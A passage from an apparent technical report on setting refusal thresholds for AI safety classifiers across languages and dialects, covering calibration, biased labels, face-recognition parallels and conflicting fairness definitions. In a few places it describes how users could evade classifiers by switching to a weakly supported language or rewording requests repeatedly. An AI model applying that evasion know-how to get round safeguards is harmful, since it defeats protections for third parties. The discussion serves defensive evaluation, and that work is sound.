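In Tamil, the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from 5% to 10%. Chinese lost only about half as much accuracy as Arabic, but it had a lower AUC and, with its own threshold, ended up with the same share of accepted answers, which accuracy alone would not have shown.

A threshold can fail to carry over even when a model stays well calibrated. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, tested Jev on commands to a voice assistant in 52 language versions, with five possible meanings for each command. Jev's average calibration error ranged from 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points across the versions and was 1.6 in American English. Yet a threshold chosen in English to keep accepted answers 95% accurate did so reliably in only 8 of the other 51 versions.

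The reason is that Jev accepted more than 99% of the English commands at that threshold and got 96.2% of them right, only 1.2 points above the promised 95%. Accuracy stayed at or above 95% in every version where it fell by 1.1 points or less, and dropped below 95% in every version where it fell by 1.2 or more. An operator who wants to use one threshold in several languages should therefore check both calibration and how far the accuracy of accepted answers exceeds the target.

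### What a separate threshold costs

Setting a new threshold for Tamil restored 95% accuracy among the accepted answers, but the models then accepted only 60% of them, down from 80% at the English threshold. Out of 1,000 Tamil answers, the English threshold accepts about 800, of which 80 are wrong, and the Tamil threshold accepts about 600, of which 30 are wrong. The Tamil threshold therefore avoids 50 errors but rejects 150 more correct answers. This happens partly because the models make more mistakes in Tamil and partly because their confidence scores are worse at distinguishing mistakes from correct answers.

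*One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (Vangala and Vangala, 2026) reports the same tradeoff in a classifier that sorts African news by topic. With a shared threshold for 16 languages, 79.5% of its automatic labels for Somali articles were right. A separate threshold for Somali raised this to 94.4%, but the share of these articles sent to a person rose from 9.5% to 42.9%. A similar classifier, which sorted tweets into three kinds of sentiment, had no training data in Oromo. With a shared threshold, 33.8% of its automatic labels for Oromo tweets were right, which is no better than guessing. With a separate threshold for Oromo, it sent 96.8% of the tweets to a person.

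A safety classifier with a single refusal threshold must either let each request through or block or reroute it, so when it is worse at separating harmful requests from harmless ones, it makes more false refusals or misses more harmful requests. Human review of the doubtful cases would prevent some of these errors, but the operator would need far more reviewers for some languages than for others.

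Du and colleagues also measured how many labelled items it takes to set a new threshold. In Tamil, accepted answers were 93.4% accurate with a threshold set on 50 items, 94.5% with 200 and 94.8% with 500. Vangala and Vangala recommend 100 to 200 labels per language.

These are averages over many random samples, but an operator has only one. If the operator picks the lowest threshold at which the sample reaches 95%, the true accuracy will be below 95% about half the time, because a threshold can reach 95% in the sample by luck. Brom compared this method with stricter ones that require strong evidence that the accuracy is at least 95%. Across 190 evaluations, the simple method failed too often in 147, while a strict method called Learn then Test did so in none.

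Strong evidence requires a minimum number of items, as it does for rare false refusals. One rule that Brom examined requires at least 58 accepted answers for a target of 95%, and 298 for a target of 99%, even if all of them are correct. A few hundred labels are therefore much too few for a strict refusal threshold.

Strictness is expensive where the model is weak. Brom set a separate threshold in each language version for Laya, a small open decision model that was much less accurate than Jev. The simple method kept the promise in 3 of 51 versions and Learn then Test in 35, but the typical number of commands that Laya decided fell from 257 per 1,000 to 45. (Brom checked each version on a single set of 1,000 commands, so the counts of 3 and 35 are themselves uncertain.)

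### How far this applies to safety classifiers

The models that Du and colleagues tested choose among options, and content safety was only one of seven task categories, along with others such as factual knowledge and tool use. The reported AUC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, not how well a score separates harmful requests from harmless ones. A wrong answer can be a false refusal or a miss, and Du and colleagues don't report the two separately. So an operator can't use the study to predict whether a refusal threshold set in English will block too much or too little in Tamil.

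Within the safety category, accuracy fell by 4.3 points outside English and confidence by 1.3, a wider gap than the average for all tasks. The gap was widest in Swahili, where confidence fell 11.6 points less than accuracy. In the most relevant test, the models judged whether a request was harmful. Their accuracy was 90.8% in English and 4.7 points lower on average in other languages. Accuracy fell much more on a test of toxic language, by 37 points in Swahili. But the models had scored only 56.6% on that test in English, and disagreement about what counts as toxic may partly explain that low score.

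### Machine-translated tests look easier

Du and colleagues used a language model to translate about a fifth of the non-English items. Accuracy on those items was 0.6 points lower than in English, compared with 4.1 points lower on items that people had translated or written. To rule out differences between the tasks, they tested the models on human and machine translations of the same questions from two benchmarks. The models did better on the machine translations in all 23 combinations of benchmark and language, and the difference was statistically significant in 12. On reading comprehension in Tamil, the models scored 15.3 points lower than in English with the human translation and 6.2 points lower with the machine translation.

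A likely reason is that a language model's translation stays close to the English wording. Some human translations may also have changed the meaning enough to make the recorded answer wrong. If so, the true loss is between the two figures. The result doesn't hold for every machine translation, since accuracy fell by 5.3 points on items that the makers of the benchmarks had machine-translated. An auditor who has a current language model translate an English safety test should still expect the translated test to make separation look better than it is for real users.

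### Improving separation

Rescaling the scores can improve calibration with little labelled data. With 500 labelled items per language, Du and colleagues reduced the average calibration error outside English from 4.1% to 2.9%, but this did not change any answers. Improving separation requires a better model. Perspective's developers added harmless comments containing words such as "gay" to the training data, and the AUC for "homosexual" in the template test rose from 0.43 to 0.91. This corrected a shift caused by particular words, which is easier than improving a model in a language it handles poorly.

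In Tamil, the loss of accuracy depended mostly on which general-purpose language model the developers had started from. All eight decision models built on Qwen3.8 lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points, and the other 17 lost between 2.9 and 5.7. One developer had published a model of each kind. The one built on Qwen3.8 lost 15.0 points, and the other lost 3.0.

Du and colleagues then trained Qwen3.8 themselves on 24,000 examples. When all the examples were in English, it lost 19.6 points in Tamil. Replacing 2,000 of them with Tamil examples reduced the loss to 13.9 points, and replacing 8,000 reduced it to 11.9. Gemma 4, the base of most of the models that did well, lost only 3.9 points before any training for the task.

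## How refusing a request differs from checking an identity

All the error rates so far depend on labels that record which requests are harmful, and people often disagree about whether a request is harmful. Face recognition is easier to test because two photographs either show the same person or they don't. In the tests by Grother and colleagues, identical twins caused false matches at every practical threshold, but these were clearly errors because twins are two people. Requests also differ from faces in what the system compares, how it can tell who belongs to which group, what a person can do about an error, and whether there is a threshold to move.

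### People disagree about what is harmful

Telling people which dialect a text is in can change whether they find it offensive. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) asked paid online workers to judge whether 1,351 tweets were offensive. Some workers saw only the tweet, some also saw its likely dialect, and some were told to consider the author's likely race. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

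| What the workers had | Offensive to me | Could offend someone |
|---|---|---|
| Only the tweet | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| The tweet and its likely dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| The tweet and the author's likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

The experiment shows that the labels depend on what the workers know, but it doesn't show which labels are right. Sap and colleagues point out that three-quarters of the workers were white, and that a wish not to seem prejudiced may have influenced their answers.

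According to Sabadin and colleagues, *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found that annotators' demographics affected how they labelled harmful posts about US elections.

A classifier trained on such labels can learn the same bias. Sap and colleagues trained one on other researchers' dataset of about 25,000 tweets, which workers had labeled. It flagged 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. Yet its overall accuracy was higher on the African American English tweets (94.3%, against 87.5%). This was possible because most tweets in the dataset were labeled offensive, so a classifier could score well by flagging nearly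 everything. The true difference in false positives may be even larger, since workers might have labeled some of the "offensive" tweets differently if they had known the dialect.

### How biased labels can make a classifier look fair

Suppose groups A and B each send 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful requests. Annotators label all of A's requests correctly but label 100 of B's harmless requests as harmful. The classifier has learned to make the same mistake.

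| | Group A | Group B, according to the labels | Group B, in truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests | 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 20 | 18 | 108 |
| False refusal rate | 2% | 2% | 10.8% |
| Harmful requests | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Harmful requests missed | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Miss rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |

An auditor who trusts the labels finds identical error rates, although the classifier wrongly blocks B's requests more than five times as often as A's. Fitting the labels better would make matters worse. A classifier that agreed with every label would appear to make no errors, but would still block 10% of B's harmless requests and none of A's. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) proves a general version of this result.

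The auditor rarely knows how many labels are wrong, but can work out how many wrong labels would change the conclusion. In the example, 19 wrong labels among B's 200 "harmful" requests could double B's false refusal rate. If the classifier had blocked all 19, the true rate would be (18 + 19) / (900 + 19), or about 4%.

Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, developed this kind of analysis for COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. The data record only who was arrested again, and police may catch offenders of one race more often than offenders of another. Journalists had found a higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white ones, and one possible defence was that the groups reoffended at different rates. Fogliato and colleagues therefore asked what would follow if white defendants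 reoffended as often as Black defendants but more of them escaped arrest. Under most assumptions about who had escaped, the differences in error rates were larger than the measured ones.

### Whether clear rules solve the problem

An operator can reply that its annotators need to agree only on whether a request breaks a written policy, not on harm in general. *Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) took this approach, giving annotators a definition of hate speech and telling them to apply it whatever their personal views.

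Annotators did not agree everywhere. Sabadin and colleagues found that French annotators labelled 55% of the harmless statements in their test as hateful, and concluded that the French items are contested. Röttger and colleagues attributed the vast majority of disagreements across all ten languages to annotators not following the guidelines, so they kept every item.

The annotators who labeled the French statements were quick to call them hateful, perhaps because many of the harmless ones quote hate speech to condemn it. They were right about only 45% of the harmless statements, but their balanced accuracy of 0.70 implies they were right about roughly 95% of the hateful ones, a gap that random carelessness can't explain. Whether their labels reflect mistakes or a different standard, a false refusal rate for French measures agreement with the test's own labels more than with French speakers.

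People can disagree about whether a request to an AI system is harmful. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people labelled borderline prompts that a strong guard model had misclassified. They agreed only moderately on which prompts were harmful, with a kappa of 0.55 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Training a classifier on these labels instead of the original ones slightly raised its F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and misses, from 0.800 to 0.811. This overall gain doesn't show whether the classifier improved for any particular group.

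In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, language models agreed with one another more than human annotators did. But they may agree because they make the same mistakes. Wang and Song found that all four of their models got the same item wrong 9.5 times as often as they would if the models' errors were independent.

An operator setting a refusal threshold should report error rates separately for clear and disputed cases, and record who labelled the items and what the labellers knew about the writer. A gap between groups that persists in the clear cases is good evidence of unequal treatment. If the gap appears only in the disputed cases, the operator first has to decide whose judgement the policy should follow.

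### A face is compared with other faces, but a request is scored alone

A false match involves two people, so its likelihood depends on both. In *Demographic Effects on Estimates of Automatic Face Recognition Performance*, O'Toole, Phillips and colleagues (2011) combined three of the best algorithms from a US government test. They set the threshold so that one in a thousand pairs of different people would match. When the pairs of different people could be of any race and sex, the system matched 79% of same-person pairs of moderate difficulty. Limiting them to two people of the same race and sex required a stricter threshold, which reduced that rate to 69%. For difficult same-person pairs, the rate fell from 15% to 8%.

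The right threshold for faces therefore depends on the population. O'Toole and colleagues give the example of an airport where flights from the Far East arrive in the morning and flights from Europe in the afternoon. The right threshold also depends on the size of the database, as the formula for searches shows.

A refusal threshold needs neither adjustment, because a safety classifier scores each request without comparing it with other users' requests. New users do not change the scores of existing users' requests, although they can change the pooled rate. A classifier is also simpler to audit. With 50 groups, a complete test of face recognition would cover 1,275 pairings (counting each group paired with itself), whereas a test of a classifier needs only 50 sets of requests.

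The disadvantage of judging a request is that its words may not show whether the sender means harm. Sabadin and colleagues illustrate this with the message "don't tell your mum about our chats", sent to a 13-year-old by an unknown adult or by an older sibling planning a surprise. A classifier given only the words must score both messages the same. If 95 of every 100 people who send the same request to an AI system have a harmless purpose, any threshold either blocks those 95 or lets the other 5 through. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) warns that guard models are especially prone to errors on ambiguous or context-dependent requests.

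More information can solve this problem, but moving the threshold cannot. In face recognition, Grother and colleagues suggest photographing the iris along with the face, because iris patterns differ even between identical twins. For requests, the extra information might be the rest of the conversation or, for some users, proof of their profession. However, Sabadin and colleagues note that a system that reads whole conversations exposes more ordinary private speech to analysis.

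### A passport records a group, but a dialect has to be guessed

One proposed remedy for unequal false match rates is a separate threshold for each demographic group. Grother and colleagues describe a border gate that would read the traveller's age, sex and origin from the passport and look up the threshold for that group. They are sceptical, partly because passports from countries with lenient thresholds could become valuable on the black market. But an impostor would still have to resemble the person in the stolen passport, and so would usually need to be of the same sex, ethnicity and approximate age.

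An AI system usually has no record of a user's dialect or language, so a program has to infer it from the text. Sap and colleagues used a program that estimates dialect from vocabulary. Its estimates correlated only weakly (0.21) with whether a tweet's author identified as African American, partly because many African Americans write in African American English only sometimes or not at all. The program is therefore a poor way to test whether a classifier treats African Americans fairly.

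Errors in guessing a user's language are also unequal. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) cites research showing that widely used language identification programs are more likely to mistake African American English for a foreign language. A system that chose a threshold by language could therefore apply the wrong one most often to the people it was meant to help.

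People in multilingual societies often mix languages in one sentence or write one language in another's script, as in romanised Hindi. An operator with separate thresholds for Hindi and English would need a rule for sentences that mix the two, and would have little data to base it on, because most safety tests contain no mixed-language text.

Face recognition has similar difficulties when there is no passport. A street camera system has no record of a passer-by's age or ethnicity, and Grother and colleagues warn that software for estimating skin tone might itself work better for some groups than for others.

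### Anyone can choose a language

People can change the language they write in more easily than their age or birthplace. If a classifier applies a more lenient threshold to one language, anyone who can write in that language can use it to get the more lenient treatment, including people who intend harm.

How much a newcomer gains by writing in group B's language depends on why the operator made B's threshold more lenient. In the invented example, the operator raised it from 2.41 to 2.91 to correct a score shift of 0.5. If the language itself causes the shift, a newcomer's harmful request in that language also scores 0.5 higher, so the miss rate stays at 5.6% and the newcomer gains nothing. If the classifier is instead worse at separating harmful from harmless requests in that language, the higher threshold lets 27.8% of the harmful ones through. If the system applies B's threshold to requests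 whose scores have not shifted, it misses 13.8% of the harmful ones. A separate threshold is therefore safest when the cause is a pure shift and the system identifies the language reliably.

People still have an incentive to switch languages under a single threshold, because a classifier that is worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in some language may miss more harmful requests there, as the larger Qwen3Guard did in Arabic. The operator should test each language with requests from people who chose it to get past the classifier, as well as with requests typical of its speakers.

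Disguise is a partial parallel between face recognition and safety classifiers. A banned gambler can try to evade a casino's cameras, and Grother and colleagues mention people who deliberately submit poor photographs to avoid recognition. In such cases, they say, the operator should treat an unreadable photograph as an alarm and investigate it. Sabadin and colleagues similarly advise that if a system barely supports a language, the absence of alerts is not evidence that nothing harmful happened. However, treating every request in a poorly supported language as an alarm would cause many false refusals, whereas most casino visitors can pose for another photograph.

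### What happens after an error

A traveller whom a border gate wrongly rejects can usually try again or see an officer, and a user whose request an AI system refuses can rephrase it. If the operator instead reroutes the request to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with some biology requests to Fable 5, the user still gets an answer. But unless the operator explains this, the user may never learn that the system flagged the request or why the answer was poor.

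A false refusal is more like a false match in a police search than an error at a border gate. The false match leaves less recourse than an error at the gate, because an innocent person whose photograph comes up cannot ask for a second attempt and may not know the search took place.

A second attempt helps only if it changes whatever caused the error. A new photograph can fix blur, but it will not make two similar faces less alike. A user who rewords a request in the same dialect may keep the features that raised its score. If the request is accepted only in standard English, the group with the most false refusals also has to do the most work to get around them.

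Frequent use makes small differences in error rates more noticeable. The formula for database searches applies here too, with requests in place of comparisons. Over 50 requests, a false refusal rate of 0.1% gives a user a 5% chance of at least one false refusal, and a rate of 0.3% gives a 14% chance. The formula assumes independent errors, but one person's requests tend to be alike, so a few users may have many false refusals while most have none.

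People with harmful intentions can also try again. With a miss rate of 5.6%, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once 44% of the time. Rewordings of one request are not independent, so the real figure is probably lower, but the miss rate for a single request still understates a persistent user's chance of success. An operator that relies on rephrasing to correct false refusals should also test repeated attempts at harmful requests.

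Human review is another form of recourse. Sabadin and colleagues recommend sending doubtful cases in poorly served languages to reviewers who speak them. This is practical for a social media post that can wait, but less practical for a chatbot whose users expect an answer within seconds. The chatbot's operator could let users appeal instead, which would come too late for an urgent question but would help correct the classifier. Reviewers would need to know which dialect or language the request is in, since this information affected workers' judgements in Sap and colleagues' experiment.

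The way a system presents cases can also affect reviewers. Grother and colleagues cite a study in which fingerprint examiners were more likely to miss the right candidate when it was far down the list. An operator should therefore measure errors both before and after review.

### Refusals without a threshold

Many refusals come from the main model's training, and these usually have no threshold to adjust. Investigative face-recognition searches have no effective threshold either, but a person makes the decision in those searches, while a model trained to refuse decides without one.

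An auditor can still count such a model's false refusals and misses for each group. But there are no scores to plot, so the cause of a gap is harder to find. The operator also can't correct the gap overnight by raising a threshold, as the British police could, and has to change the model's instructions or retrain it.

Instructions may not be enough, since a written definition of hate speech did not close the gaps that Wang and Song found in missed hate against women. The models' explanations for their verdicts suggest why. When they missed a hateful statement about women, three of the four models described it as personal dislike or denied that it was aimed at a group 56–73% of the time. They did this at most 7% of the time when they correctly flagged the same statement about another group. These explanations may not reflect how the models reached their verdicts. The models were also labeling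 text, and a model deciding whether to answer a request might respond differently to instructions.

A developer can sometimes create a score. Wang and Song asked each model to report its confidence with every verdict, and the refusal tokens described earlier provide a probability that a developer can compare with a threshold. The operator would still have to check that the score separates harmful requests from harmless ones in every group.

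Buyers of face-recognition systems do not always control the threshold. Grother and colleagues note that vendors usually specify it for one-to-one checks. Similarly, a company that builds a product on another company's AI model may be able to measure unequal refusals but not correct them.

When a system has both a classifier and a model trained to refuse, the operator needs to know which of them refused a request. Suppose the classifier wrongly blocks 1% of a group's harmless requests and the model wrongly refuses 2% of the rest. The group's total false refusal rate is then about 3%. Switching off the classifier would reduce it to about 2% at best, and not at all if the model refused all the requests the classifier had been blocking.

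### Which lessons carry over

| Lesson from face recognition | Carries over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Measure both kinds of error for each group, at the setting in use | Fully | This requires only decisions, so it also works for refusals without a threshold |
| Do not rely on a low pooled error rate | Fully | A small group can have a high rate in either kind of system |
| Test again after changing the system, the threshold or the kind of input | Fully | Error rates depend on all three |
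| Treat the test labels as the truth | Partly | This is reasonable for clear cases, but people disagree about others |
| Collect more information when one measurement cannot settle a case | Partly | Context can show what a request means, but collecting it reduces privacy |
| Give each group its own threshold | Partly | The system may misidentify a language or dialect, and users can switch |
| Let people try again or ask for a human decision | Partly | Rewording may not remove the cause, and review may come too late |
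| Correct a gap by moving the threshold | Partly | This can work for score shifts in a separate classifier, but not for most refusals trained into a model |
| Test every pairing of groups | Not at all | The classifier does not compare one user's request with another's |
| Make the threshold stricter as the database grows | Not at all | The number of users does not affect a request's score |

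## Deciding which error rates to hold equal

An operator can treat groups equally in several ways, but usually not in all of them at once. Choosing among them is partly a moral decision. Narayanan (2018) points out in *21 Fairness Definitions and Their Politics* that mathematical definitions of fairness involve values and politics.

### The candidate aims

In the table, F is a group's false refusal rate, M is its miss rate, and precision is the share of its blocked requests that are harmful.

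| Aim | Formula | Who is likely to favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal false refusal rates | F(A) = F(B) | Harmless users in the group that the classifier blocks most |
| Equal miss rates | M(A) = M(B) | People harmed by what gets through in their own language |
| Both | F(A) = F(B) and M(A) = M(B) | Anyone who wants the classifier to work equally well for everyone |
| Equal precision | precision(A) = precision(B) | Staff who review blocked requests |
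| A cap for the worst-served group | Lowest total error with F ≤ γ in every group | Operators and regulators who want a guaranteed minimum standard |

The first aim corresponds to what *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls equal opportunity. People who merit the favourable outcome should be equally likely to get it, whatever their group. In lending, these are the people who would repay a loan. For a safety classifier, the favourable outcome is getting an answer, and the people who merit it are harmless users.

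Equal miss rates matter most to people whom the system protects poorly. Sabadin and colleagues cite research in which language models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in languages with little training data as in well-resourced ones, even when users were not trying to get it.

Precision is convenient for an operator, who can measure it by reviewing only what the system blocked. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) uses it, and estimates that about 1 in 10 of the posts Meta removed had broken no rule. But harm can grow while precision stays the same, because Meta makes more mistakes when it removes more content, as its *False Positive Volume* explains. Precision can also be high because a classifier flags very little. In tests of non-English prompts, *SingGuard* (2026) found that several guard models had high precision but missed many harmful prompts.

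An operator can achieve strict equality by making things worse for the better-off group. A cap avoids this problem, which Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call "levelling down" in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. They propose minimum standards for every group instead. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, show that if a model minimises the error rate for the worst-off group, no group has a higher error rate than it would under any model that equalises the rates. A classifier that blocked nothing would meet the cap, so the cap needs a matching limit on misses.

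### Why the aims conflict

Suppose a classifier has a false refusal rate of 1% and a miss rate of 5% in both groups, but 1 request in 1,000 is harmful in group A and 1 in 10,000 in group B. Out of a million requests from each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 1,000 | 100 |
| Harmful requests blocked | 950 | 95 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 9,990 | 9,999 |
| Precision | 8.7% | 0.9% |

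Both error rates are equal, yet a blocked request from A is more than nine times as likely to be harmful as one from B. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the formula that connects these figures. If p is the share of a group's requests that are harmful, known as its base rate, then

F = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − M)

If two groups have the same precision and the same miss rate but different base rates, their false refusal rates must differ. For B to have a precision of 8.7% with a miss rate of 5%, its false refusal rate would have to be about 0.1%.

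The operator can't get that result by moving B's threshold alone, because raising it also means missing more harmful requests. If the scores follow bell curves with equal spread, B reaches a precision of 8.7% at a false refusal rate of 0.08% and a miss rate of about 20%. The operator could instead lower A's precision to 0.9%, but at the same miss rate this would require blocking 10% of A's harmless requests.

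Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. Journalists had found that its error rates were unequal for Black and white defendants, and its developer, Northpointe, replied that the tool's precision was about the same for both groups. Both claims were accurate. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so equal precision made unequal error rates unavoidable.

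Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, without any threshold. They considered three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated probabilities within each group.
- Harmless cases have the same average score in both groups.
- Harmful cases have the same average score in both groups.

All three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the scores predict perfectly. For each group, let p be the base rate of harmful cases, x the average score of harmful cases, and y the average score of harmless ones. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate, so px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to p / (1 − p) = y / (1 − x). If x and y are the same in both groups, p must be the same too, unless prediction is perfect, with x equal to 1 and y equal to 0.

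Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the conditions can hold approximately only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. This result rules out little when harm is rare, because it compares base rates by subtraction. Rates of 0.1% and 0.01% are only 0.09 percentage points apart, so they count as nearly equal. The tenfold ratio between them still matters in Chouldechova's formula, so the conflict over precision remains.

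*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of the trade-offs that equalizing error rates can involve. With one threshold, the group with the higher base rate had a false positive rate of 26.7% and a miss rate of 28.2%, while the other group had a false positive rate of 9.3% and a miss rate of 52.6%. Lowering the second group's threshold brought both of its error rates to about 27%, which halved its misses but nearly tripled its false positives. By Chouldechova's formula, its precision fell from 68.5% to about 54%.

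### The case for one threshold

Suppose a false refusal costs f and a miss costs m. If a request has probability p of being harmful, blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p)f and answering it has an expected cost of pm. Blocking is cheaper when

p > f / (f + m)

The user's group does not appear in this formula. If the probabilities are calibrated and each type of error does the same harm to everyone, a single threshold therefore minimizes total harm. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) proved this for decisions about detaining defendants before trial. A single threshold also holds everyone to the same standard, because the operator never blocks one person's request while answering another that is more likely to be harmful.

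A single threshold usually produces unequal error rates. In the example, if a miss is 258 times as bad as a false refusal, the threshold is a 0.39% probability that the request is harmful. If scores follow bell curves, group A keeps its original false refusal rate of 1% and miss rate of 5%. A request from group B needs stronger signs of harm to reach the same probability, so B's false refusal rate is 0.18% and its miss rate is 14%.

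Giving B the same error rates as A would block about 8,200 more of B's harmless requests per million and stop about 9 more harmful ones. That is roughly 870 false refusals for each extra harmful request stopped, but the operator has decided to accept at most 258.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues measured the trade-off with data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. A single threshold that detained 30% of all defendants would have detained 32% of the Black defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime and 14% of the white defendants who did not. Equalising these rates while detaining the same number of people would have led released defendants to commit an estimated 7% more violent crime.

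False positive rates can also mislead. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, point out that a group's rate falls if more low-risk people join it, even if nobody else is treated differently. Similarly, a group's false refusal rate would fall if its members began asking for thousands of recipes, even though the classifier still blocked its nurses as often. Corbett-Davies and Goel could also equalise the false positive rates in the Broward data by making the predictions for Black defendants much worse, lowering the AUC from 0.76 to 0.57.

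### Whether the premises hold for a safety classifier

Most guard models do not produce **calibrated probabilities**. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models and found them generally overconfident. Among those that classify prompts, the best had an average calibration error of 14.4 percentage points. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) used a different set of tests and reported errors of 12.7 points for Llama Guard 4, 25.8 for a Granite Guardian model and 8.8 for its own model. Even with an error of 8.8 points, one cannot assume that a score of 0.39% corresponds to a true probability of 0.39%.

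These tests also contain a far larger share of harmful items than ordinary traffic. Suppose that on a test where half the items are harmful, 90% of the items scored 0.9 are harmful. If harmful and harmless requests otherwise look the same in real traffic as in the test, a request with that score has a 0.9% chance of being harmful in group A and a 0.09% chance in group B. Unless the classifier takes each group's base rate into account, its scores can't be calibrated for both groups. An operator who wanted a single threshold for the probability of harm would then need a different score threshold for each group.

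The argument for one threshold therefore does not justify applying one threshold to uncorrected scores, as most operators do. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept this point and favour taking sex into account when estimating risk, because women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5.

Calibrated scores can also be discriminatory. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who detains anyone with a risk above 30%, but assigns every white defendant the average risk for white defendants, 20%, and so detains none of them. A safety classifier could do the same by accident in a language it handles poorly. If it scores every prompt close to the average risk for that language, and that average is below the threshold, it will block almost nothing in that language.

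**Equal harm.** A refusal does more harm to a nurse with an urgent question about an overdose than to someone who wants a limerick. It may also do more harm in a language with few other sources of information. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that differences in harm can justify different thresholds, and that a single threshold may fail when a decision has large effects on other people. Such effects are the main reason for having a safety classifier.

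A group sometimes has more false refusals because more of its requests are borderline. But that can't explain why the NSFW-T filter blocked harmless prompts in African American English twice as often as the same prompts in standard English.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) describes another way the argument can fail. If police watch one group more closely, its harmless members collect more of the records that a risk tool counts against them. In the paper's example, the false positive rate is 1.1% in the less policed group and 14.8% in the other, though the tool catches the same share of dangerous people in both. Similarly, a safety classifier that treats drug names as a sign of danger could wrongly flag nurses more often, because they mention drugs in their ordinary work.

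Precision helps to tell these explanations apart. If a group has more false refusals because more of its requests are harmful, its precision should normally be at least as high as other groups'. If the group has more false refusals, lower precision and a similar miss rate, the classifier is probably overstating the risk of its requests. Both checks depend on the labels, which may be biased against the group.

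### The reply from equal opportunity

Even if every premise held, a single probability threshold would treat some harmless people worse because of what others in their group do. In the example, the classifier blocks a request from A if its content is about 4 times as typical of harmful requests as of harmless ones. For B, the content must be about 39 times as typical, so a harmless user in A can be refused on about a tenth of the evidence needed to refuse one in B.

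*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), a paper on detecting data that reveals people's group membership, makes the same calculation for a probability threshold of 95%. To reach it, the evidence has to be about 614 times as likely under one explanation as under the other when the base rate is 3%, but 4.75 times as likely when the base rate is 80%. The paper proposes setting the threshold on the strength of the evidence instead of on the probability. In the example with A and B, this would give both groups the same error rates.

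Hardt and colleagues also make an argument about incentives. When a classifier is uncertain about a group, a single threshold can put the burden of that uncertainty on the group's members, who can't improve the classifier. Equal opportunity shifts the burden to the company, giving it a reason to make the improvements itself.

"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) used 301,536 US credit scores to estimate how much profit a lender would lose by equalising error rates across races. A single threshold for all races would have earned 99.3% of the maximum profit. Equal opportunity, which requires approving the same share of creditworthy applicants in each race, would have earned 92.8%. Equalising both error rates would have earned only 80.2%, because the lender would have had to classify every group as poorly as the group whose repayment was hardest to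 predict.

The incentive argument is weaker for a safety classifier. A lender that accepts more risk loses its own money, but when a classifier misses a harmful request, much of the harm falls on people other than the operator and the user. The weight equal opportunity deserves therefore depends on the harm the classifier is meant to prevent.

### Costs by category of harm

The formula for the threshold shows how much the category matters. In the table, the two groups and the bell curves stay the same, and only the weight given to a miss changes.

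| Cost of a miss, in false refusals | Probability threshold | False refusal rate, A | False refusal rate, B | Miss rate, A | Miss rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.01% | 0.001% | 40% | 63% |
| 258 | 0.39% | 1.0% | 0.18% | 5% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 8.0% | 2.4% | 0.5% | 2.4% |

When a miss does little harm, hardly anyone is wrongly refused, and the difference between the groups is tiny in absolute terms. This difference is largest where a miss does the most harm.

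A weapons classifier belongs near the bottom of the table. If an AI system helps someone build a biological weapon, the victims could come from any group, so equal miss rates would not particularly benefit A or B. The important figures are the total number of misses and the miss rate in the weakest language, since attackers can choose which language to use. Equalizing false refusal rates would have serious drawbacks here. Raising A's threshold until its false refusal rate fell to 2.4% would let through about 18 more harmful requests per million. Lowering B's threshold until its rate rose to 8% would stop only about 2 more, and would block about 56,000 more harmless ones.

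When a profanity classifier misses, usually somebody just reads a rude word, often the person who asked for it. A false refusal can imply that a person's ordinary way of speaking is unacceptable. An operator therefore has little reason to tolerate a large difference in false refusal rates between dialects, and can accept more misses by raising the threshold until the false refusal rate is low for all of them.

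Harassment is different because abuse written in Arabic mostly reaches people who read Arabic. Speakers of a language are therefore harmed by both kinds of error, so similar miss rates across languages are a reasonable aim.

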